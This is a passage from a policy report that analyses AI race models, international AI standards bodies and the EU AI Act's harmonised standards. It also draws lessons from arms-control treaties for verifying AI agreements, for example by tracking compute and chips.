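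The recommendation to leave low-risk races alone depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the unsafe team, which loses its profits. This is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If other companies or the public were also harmed, safety would be the better choice at much lower levels of risk. The method also assumes that teams have time to learn by copying each other, but there are only a few frontier developers, and one that loses a decisive race may have no chance to try a different strategy.

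Results also depend on differences between the players. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that conflict and the need for regulation both shrink when some teams have far more connections and influence than others. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with AI language models in a similar race game and finds that the language models play more extreme strategies. Simulations with AI players may therefore be a poor guide to what people running companies would do.

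### When rivals can slow down and respond

In *Racing to the Precipice*, companies choose a fixed safety level, whereas Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading AI gets ahead of it. "Pacing" means developing AI only as fast as safety research allows.

Let α (alpha) be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β (beta) the rate at which its rival's capability reduces that profit, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. The outcome depends on the rate at which disasters would occur if both companies raced ahead of safety:

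- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting joint pacing is impossible, because either company would gain by racing.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last, but unlimited racing cannot.

If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, even though it also makes racing a little less dangerous.

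A shared standard could help most in the middle range, where both companies would prefer pacing but may be stuck in a race. It could move them from racing to pacing by letting each know what to expect of the other. When safety research has fallen far behind, the leader in this model keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that whether faster disclosure helps sustain pacing depends on the level of danger. If the danger is too low, pacing can't last even if companies reveal their internal models sooner. In the middle range, it can last only if companies reveal new capabilities quickly enough for a rival to respond. When the danger is high enough, pacing can last however long companies take to disclose. An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay in disclosure.

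This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but the teams in their model cannot respond to a breach, so they can learn only how close the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may play a different role when agreements are possible. A rule that requires companies to publish their capabilities could make a close race worse if adopted alone, but still be essential to enforcing a limit on those capabilities.

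*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the danger that a company's speed creates for others, and the contest for the prize. Making a company pay for the damage it might cause would address the danger to others but not the contest, so the company might still hurry to stop a rival from winning.

### Is AI development really this kind of race?

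Many of these models assume that the race has a single winner, but Askell and colleagues doubt that this is always true. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and these advantages may outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no end point. If so, companies would still want to stay ahead, but they would compete repeatedly and could punish each other's breaches, as the repeated-game argument requires. A company with a large lead also has less reason to trade safety for speed.

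A race with several winners creates a different danger, because each winner may deploy an unsafe system. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both sides invest less in safety when the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, because each pays the full cost of its precautions but controls only part of the risk. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. A standard that covered only the leaders would then leave out the developers most likely to cause harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* offers some reassurance about states. In its model, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up, provided its rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable.

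The models also tend to assume that safety slows development. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality. Customers want AI that works reliably, so fierce competition can lead companies to spend more on preventing many kinds of accident. The same study argues that frontier companies neglect research on rare catastrophes. Competition might therefore be enough to secure everyday reliability, while a shared standard would be most useful for dangers that customers do not notice or pay to avoid.

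For those dangers, a race may do more harm than the simple trade-off suggests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing shortens the time researchers have to study AI at each level of capability and draws people away from safety work. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), safety improves with time according to the formula 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is time and λ is how fast researchers learn. If λ were 0.2 a year, the first year of work would raise the chance of success by 18 percentage points, and the tenth by only 3. On those illustrative figures, a rule that prevented the most hurried releases would improve safety much more than one that added a year to an already long delay.

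The assumption that everyone knows the risk is the hardest to defend. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their exact chance of causing a disaster. Askell and colleagues note that developers may be overconfident about their systems and find it hard to predict how they will fail. A regulator that cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lenient. Han and colleagues add that a technology's danger may become clear only after it is widely adopted and difficult to control. States might find it easiest to agree early on, when they know least about what the standard should require.

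Uncertainty also makes breaches harder to recognise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies can see how far safety research has advanced, so they know when a rival has gone too fast. Real companies may disagree about this in good faith. One may think it is pacing while the other sees a breach and starts to race. To prevent that, they would need to agree on how to measure safety as well as how much to require.

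## What have technical standards bodies been able to settle?

Rival developers who want to coordinate the pace of their work need an agreed measure of safety. Technical standards bodies write agreed measures and procedures, as they did for screws, shipping containers and computer networks long before AI. Their committees bring together engineers from rival companies and states, and most of their standards have no legal force when first published.

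### Who votes

The most active international committee on AI is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) reports that SC 42 had 51 participating members and 26 observers in November 2025, among them the United States, China and Russia. The committee had published or was preparing 82 AI standards.

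A member proposes a standard, and national bodies send experts to a working group, which writes a draft and revises it in response to comments until the members reach consensus. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group concerned on a matter of substance. It doesn't require unanimity. The national bodies then vote, and the draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In a vote among 51 countries, 13 votes against would block a draft, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone.

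Other bodies have different voters:

| Body | Who decides | How a text passes |
|---|---|---|
| **ISO and IEC** | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against |
| **IEEE**, an engineers' association | Individual engineers or, in some projects, companies | At least 75% of the voting group must vote, and 75% of those must approve |
| **ITU**, the United Nations telecommunications agency | Governments have the last word on texts that affect regulation, though companies help to write them | Usually by consensus |
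| **CEN and CENELEC**, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC | National standards bodies from 34 countries | A majority weighted by the size of each country |

The choice of body can favour one side before drafting begins. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that American members are heavily over-represented at the IEEE. Some large American companies have left the ITU's work, which critics say suffers from weak procedures and politically motivated proposals. ISO and IEC look more neutral, but they are slow and usually revise a standard only every five years. They also sell most of their standards, so small developers have to pay to read them.

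### How a voluntary text gains force

Hennessy and Mügge report that about 80% of CEN and CENELEC's 19,000 standards are purely voluntary. The rest are harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests in support of a law. Once the Commission has cited one in the European Union's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to prove that its method meets those requirements.

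The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or unsuitable for the purpose. A country that helps to write an ISO standard may therefore influence regulations in countries it has no power over. Buyers such as governments and banks can also make a voluntary standard a condition of doing business with them by accepting only suppliers with a certain certificate.

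None of these routes works on a developer that doesn't need the market in question. They also work only on products that somebody sells, so they do little about a model that a company trains and uses in secret.

### A standard that leaves the level of risk open

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in 2023, is the best-known AI standard. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its affairs, not the properties of its products. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, decide how to treat them, and consider how its systems could affect people and society. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and incident reporting, and the organisation may leave out a control if it gives a reason. An outside auditor can then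 certify that the organisation meets the standard.

Under the standard, each organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose two developers each estimate a 1% chance that a new model will help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. One has a written limit of 0.1% and holds the model back, while the other has a limit of 2% and releases it. Both can hold the same certificate if they followed their procedures and kept records. The standard makes it easier for an inspector to find out who made the decision and why, but it does not make the two developers equally safe.

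This openness helps explain how so many countries could accept the text, but it also made the text less useful to regulators. Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI, such as software for selecting job applicants, to have a quality management system. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting this requirement, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their aims and their concept of risk. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation weighs against its own objectives, so a recall that would ruin a company is a grave risk even if nobody gets hurt. In the Act, risk means the likelihood and severity of harm.

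### The advantage of arriving early and organised

Even a modest technical rule can cost some companies far more than others, because those whose products already comply have nothing to change. The political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe studied which companies get this advantage in a 2003 article and their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They focused on ISO and IEC, which produce about 85% of all international product standards. They surveyed companies in several industries in the United States and Europe about how they took part in international standard-setting and how much influence they thought they had.

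European companies tended to do better than American ones, which Mattli and Büthe attribute to how each side organises standards at home. A European country normally has one recognised national body that gathers its industry's views and presents a single position to ISO. The United States has hundreds of private standards organisations that compete with each other, so American companies often heard of a proposal late or sent conflicting messages. By the time they objected, the draft was well developed and other delegations did not want to reopen it.

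This finding qualifies Krasner's claim that power decides which rule states adopt, since the largest economy often lost. But it rests on companies' own reports of their influence, which may be mistaken. The surveys also date from when China played a much smaller role in these committees. Hennessy and Mügge write that the Chinese government now openly strives to be a rule-maker, but also cite research that finds more European and North American influence in information technology.

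If the finding holds for AI, a frontier developer with the best models could lose an argument over a safety test to a competitor that sent people to every meeting for three years. But the developer could then ignore the result unless a law or an important customer required it to comply. Losing a vote mattered more to the manufacturers in the surveys because they could not sell incompatible valves or plugs.

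### China's wireless standard

The dispute over WAPI, a Chinese method of securing wireless networks, shows what happens when a large state refuses to give way on a standard. Early Wi-Fi followed an IEEE standard whose security was easy to break. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use WAPI instead. It disclosed the encryption method only to a small group of Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them, often a competitor.

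This was largely a distributive conflict. Everybody wanted wireless devices that worked together securely, but the owners of each technology stood to gain if theirs became the common one. China could hold out longer than most countries because its market was big enough to support a separate standard. Secrecy worsened the conflict because foreign engineers could not check the method for weaknesses or hidden access.

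The United States government treated the requirement as a trade barrier, and in April 2004 China agreed to postpone it indefinitely. China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC, where it competed with an improved IEEE standard. In 2006 the national bodies approved the IEEE text and rejected WAPI. China complained unsuccessfully that the process had been unfair. From 2009, Chinese regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI.

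The vote settled which text was the international standard, but not what manufacturers had to build for China. Manufacturers eventually put both methods into the same phone, which added some cost but meant neither side had to give way. Developers could handle some rival AI tests the same way, by running both the American and the Chinese test on each model. That would not help if one government required access to a model's weights and the other forbade it.

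### Experts cooperate more readily than governments

WAPI was an unusually bitter case. von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, finds that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on AI standards in transnational bodies. Governments are much less willing to cooperate on global ethical standards in international organisations. She explains the difference by three variables:

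- **Actors:** the members of the organisation, who may be engineers or government representatives.
- **Issues:** the subjects on which it sets standards, which may be technical or ethical.
- **Games:** the strategic situations that arise when members try to set standards in that type of organisation.

Agreeing on a definition of "training data" is close to a pure coordination problem, so engineers who know each other's work have little reason to quarrel over it. A rule on facial recognition in public places is harder to settle because it affects how a government treats its citizens, and diplomats answer to that government. Companies also have reasons to prefer the technical work. *Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) finds that standards for machine-learning methods and data exchange encourage companies to invest, while frameworks on privacy and social effects discourage investment.

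Von Ingersleben-Seip calls her empirical analysis preliminary, and the three variables are hard to separate. Engineers usually discuss technical issues that resemble coordination problems, while diplomats usually discuss contested ones, so it is unclear from the pattern alone whether the people or the subject made the difference. Governments have also agreed on ethics when the text required little of them. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, though the United States was not a member at the time.

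It would be more informative to give the contested issues to the engineers. The European Union has done roughly that.

### Europe's late standards

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, among other things, and leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has more than 1,000 experts, more than any of their other technical committees. It has to deal with threats to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as well as the usual questions of product safety.

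Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards, due in August 2025, would not be ready until 2026. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts that February, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The blogger adamleonsmith blames the complexity of the task, a tight timetable, the need for consensus in a diverse committee, and requirements in the Act that no international standard had covered before. These explanations overlap, so the delay is only moderate evidence that standards are hard to agree on because of the subject matter rather than the people involved.

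In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure for developing standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts, with the aim of having the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS notes that the plan also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus. The two bodies put speed ahead of full agreement, which is awkward because their authority comes from consensus.

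The first of the standards, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, a purpose for which the Commission had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. Companies that already use the ISO standard can still map its system onto the Act's duties, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British edition. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation of EN 18286 in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. Companies that follow the standard are now presumed to comply with Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains.

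EN 18286 deals with how a company organises and documents its work, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in claiming that the standard "changes everything". Separate standards are meant to cover risk management, cybersecurity and the logging of what a system does. All of these standards, including EN 18286, concern high-risk uses. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies for now on a code of practice.

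The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the law's recitals give the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. A company that dislikes a draft therefore has less to gain by dragging out the discussion, because it may end up with the legal duty and no standard to follow.

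### The quarrel over who writes them

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, says a few large technology companies dominate JTC 21. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports the group's count of 143 members, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society. The Commission cites a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

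Outsiders can't easily tell which count is closer to the truth. The first covers a fraction of a committee with over 1,000 experts, and a questionnaire covers only the people who answer it. A consultant with technology companies as clients might be counted as corporate in one and independent in the other. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about each other's affiliations. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics on the subject.

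It also defended a central role for industry, because companies have much of the expertise and are the main users of the standards. Other groups have some influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its standards work, which covers more than AI. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing to EN 18286 from the start. But if Mattli and Büthe are right about what brings influence, a group that can pay for only one expert gains less from a committee seat than a company that can send someone to every meeting.

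The secrecy of standards work is also in legal dispute. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them. The Commission replied that drafts, agendas and minutes are different, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. Negotiations over the standard have ended by then. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the court had not ruled on access to these documents. In November, after an inquiry of more than a year, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

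The Commission keeps some control over the standards. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and Hennessy and Mügge describe their involvement, especially on fundamental rights, as exceptional. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and if the standards prove inadequate it can write "common specifications" to replace them. In early 2026 it had no plans to do so, but the possibility gives the committee a reason to reach agreement. The apparently voluntary consensus in Europe therefore depends partly on a public authority that could act without it.

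### Government institutes as a faster route

Governments have also set up their own technical bodies. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and several others followed. An international network of these institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. The institutes test models and compare methods, which they can do without waiting for a committee of 51 countries to agree.

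*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* considers three groups in which the institutes might write standards, and rates each on speed of response, legitimacy and expertise.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Like-minded states** | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| **The United States and China, perhaps with others** | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
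| **A worldwide group, as on SC 42** | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

The paper's ratings are matters of judgement, but they point to a difficulty in agreeing on shared thresholds. The group best placed to do so does not include China, whose compliance would matter most to the United States. The group that includes both countries is better suited to an incident plan, which would not require either country to limit its AI development.

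The institutes also depend on their governments, whose priorities changed quickly. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus to crime and national security. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's new tasks included guarding American companies against foreign regulation that the US government considered burdensome, which makes it a party to the distributive conflict as well as a source of expertise. In December 2025 the institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

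The word "safety" no longer appeared in any of the three names. Measurement is still a sensible focus for the network, because members can agree on how to run a test while disagreeing about what to do with the result. The new name suits a body that coordinates its members and leaves decisions about restraint to them.

### What goes back to governments

Standards committees have fully resolved some conflicts, such as those over terminology and record formats, because a developer that uses the same terms or format as everyone else has no reason to stop. Their record on distributive conflicts is mixed. A committee can vote between two texts, and companies that need to sell compatible products will usually follow the winner, but a state with a large enough market can keep its own rule anyway, as China did with its wireless security standard, WAPI.

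It is harder still to settle how much danger to accept, because expertise alone can't decide it. Hennessy and Mügge make this point about biased algorithms. An engineer can measure how often a hiring system wrongly rejects women and men, but deciding how large a difference to tolerate is an ethical question. The AI Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system until it is "acceptable", but gives no figure. Legislators left the details to the committee, whose experts have no mandate to decide how much risk the public should accept. If the experts leave the choice to each company, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, commercial rivals set their own limits.

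Standards bodies have even less to offer on enforcement. They cannot inspect a laboratory without its consent or fine anyone. A company may lose a contract if its certificate lapses, but that is a small loss compared with a decisive lead in AI. Only governments could impose larger penalties, and the United States and China would have to impose them on their own developers.

A government could take back the choice it had delegated by setting the highest risk it would allow and asking a committee to write the test. The test would have to show reliably whether a model met that limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes Britain's AI Safety Institute as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the results, and nobody can foresee every situation in which a model might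 do harm. Until testing improves, rivals could still argue over whether a model met the limit.

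## Which treaties on dangerous technologies held, and could AI meet their conditions?

Governments have often had to judge whether a rival was keeping to an agreed limit. Their treaties on battleships, germ weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and chemical weapons handled this in different ways, and some lasted much better than others.

| | What the parties wanted | How others found breaches | What happened to violators | Result |
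|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | To avoid a costly race in battleships | Espionage and press reports | Very little | Limits held for over a decade, then Japan left |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | To give up weapons of doubtful military value | An accident and a defector | Private protests | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | To protect the ozone layer without losing markets | National reports and air measurements | Help to comply, backed by trade limits | Almost complete phase-out |
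| **Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993** | To destroy old stockpiles and stop others building new ones | Inspections, and laboratory tests after attacks | Sanctions and lost voting rights | Members destroyed their declared stockpiles, but some attacks continued |

These four treaties are not a fair sample, because failed negotiations leave no treaty to study. Governments also tend to sign what they expect to keep, as Downs and his co-authors argued. Each treaty had several unusual features, so we can't tell from the ozone case alone whether trade limits, payments or cheap substitutes mattered most. Four cases are still enough to disprove sweeping claims, such as that rivals never limit their weapons.

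### Making it pay to join

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and members later agreed to phase them out completely by 1996. American manufacturers came to support international limits, partly because they hoped to sell substitutes. China and India had done little to cause the problem and wanted cheap refrigeration.

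In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explained why environmental treaties often achieve little and why this one did better. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Suppose there are ten identical countries. A country that cuts its emissions loses 3.5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gains 6.5. But a country that leaves while the other nine keep cutting gets 9, so the full treaty collapses.

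A treaty with four members is stable. Each member gains 0.5, and if one left, the other three would stop cutting because a benefit of 3 would no longer cover the cost of 3.5. If cutting cost 9.5 instead, it would be worthwhile only if all ten countries took part. None would leave, but each would gain only 0.5. In Barrett's model, a treaty that relies only on the threat of collapse attracts many members when even full cooperation would bring little gain.

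The Montreal Protocol added trade restrictions. Members stopped buying CFCs and many products containing them from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped selling CFCs to them. Suppose each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5 and doesn't affect the member's own. A country that leaves the full treaty now gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, which is less than the 6.5 it gets by staying. Once six countries have joined, each outsider does better by joining too. The Protocol took effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so it began with enough members to put outsiders at a disadvantage.

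For some members, the conflict of interests was nearly resolved before the Montreal Protocol existed. The American government estimated that the United States would gain about 3.6 trillion dollars over the long term, mainly from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of 21 billion. The country would have gained more than it spent even if it had acted alone. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their added costs of switching to other chemicals.

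When Russia could not meet its deadline in the mid-1990s, other treaty members combined aid with limits on its exports. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They could detect the emissions in the air even though the factories were secret. Later research traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery.

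### Bans with and without inspectors

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons are easier to compare because both ban weapons that harm people through disease or poison, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors.

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, judging that they added little to its nuclear arsenal. Britain and the Soviet Union joined it in sponsoring the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

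Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its programme behind a network of apparently civilian institutes called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of being caught after 14 years deters cheating only if *δ* is above about 0.95 a year.

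The discovery brought little punishment. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev or upset other negotiations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The Soviet case fits that criticism, though Western patience may also have made it easier for Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, to admit to the programme in 1992.

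In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. US officials said the inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under international inspection. The United States and Russia both wanted to get rid of ageing stockpiles, and inspections assured each that the other was destroying its own. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared.

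Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reports that companies pressed for limits on these visits to protect their trade secrets. The treaty also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no member has ever demanded one. The option may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows whether a powerful state would open a sensitive military site.

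The Chemical Weapons Convention was less effective against a government willing to lie. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had carried out several chemical attacks after joining. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia had vetoed United Nations sanctions.

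### Counting battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty worked for over a decade without inspectors. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleship fleets they could hardly afford. The treaty set the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3, with 1.75 each for France and Italy.

Fixed ratios eased worries about relative gains, but the parties had to agree on the numbers. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60% in return for a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications at several of their Pacific bases. American code-breakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew Japan would give way. Many Japanese naval officers still resented the ratio.

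Governments could check the main naval limits with just spies and newspapers. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that battleships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in open shipyards. Governments therefore had time to respond to a breach. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought these hardly mattered.

The navies put more effort into ships that the Washington treaty limited less. It capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so they competed to build more of them until the London treaty of 1930 restricted cruisers further. Japan also secretly broke some of the Washington limits. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and its limits expired at the end of 1936.

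Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaty with holding down spending on large warships for more than a decade, even as spending on other weapons continued. They attribute its collapse to political changes in Japan and Germany. Better monitoring would not have saved the treaty, because Japan left openly. It managed the conflict only while Japan's leaders thought their share was acceptable.

### What inspectors might learn

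The interwar powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, so spies alone could not check such limits. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused because it feared inspections would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen.

Coe and Vaynman build a general theory from this problem. They argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors may also learn where to attack, so an agreement must reveal enough to reassure one side without making the other vulnerable.

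In their model, one state is tempted to arm secretly and the other monitors it. In any short period, a secret attempt succeeds with probability *λ* (lambda). If it fails, monitoring exposes it with probability *τ* (tau). Let *G* be the gain from success, *k* the cost of trying, and *S* the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. Leaving out the discount for time, the first state can be relied on to comply if

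[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, including after a successful attempt, since that also becomes public. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus the cost of cheating. If *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 0.5, *S* = 4 and *G* = 20, monitoring has to catch at least 31% of failed attempts. If the prize *G* doubles to 40, it has to catch at least 86%.

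Suppose that monitoring good enough to catch more than 60% of attempts to cheat would reveal so many of the other state's weaknesses that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the deal. Agreement is then possible with the smaller prize but not the larger one. If inspections created no such danger, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

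The theory also implies that a state may refuse inspectors to protect its security, even if it has suspended its weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so to protect Saddam Hussein. American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams while trying to overthrow him, and the security office responsible for hiding weapons also guarded him. The United States took the obstruction as evidence that weapons existed.

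Better inspection design can sometimes ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. During talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators later devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also decided by then that its generals exaggerated the danger of inspections. In a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

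Vaynman and Volpe tested a related theory on 24 military technologies. Their sample avoids part of the selection problem because it includes some technologies that no treaty limits. They asked how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Mature long-range missiles: several agreements | Warships: agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections |
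| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intensive inspections | Cyber weapons and most drones: almost no agreements |

States accepted inspections of nuclear plants because inspecting them reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in what they call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections reveal too much. Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and inspecting that code could expose many other weapons and products. On this view, controls on military AI face obstacles that will remain even when governments understand the technology better.

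### What could outsiders check?

The prospects are better if inspectors look at the hardware that AI needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking for large training runs, since more computation tends to produce more capable models. Ideally inspectors would check whether a model was dangerous, but the paper considers this impossible for now because people understand the dangers too poorly.

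Most proposals would regulate training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The international proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues set thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range, and most are lower than the EU's.

New chips are probably the easiest part of the system to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each AI chip at the factory and track it to an approved data centre.

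They could also check a chip's location later. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a trusted server can time a chip's reply to a signal. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The United States could use this method to enforce its own export controls, which would test it before a treaty depended on it.

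At a known data centre, inspectors could count chips and look for unauthorised equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible now, though they need many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six methods, each of which could in principle work alone:

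- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do.
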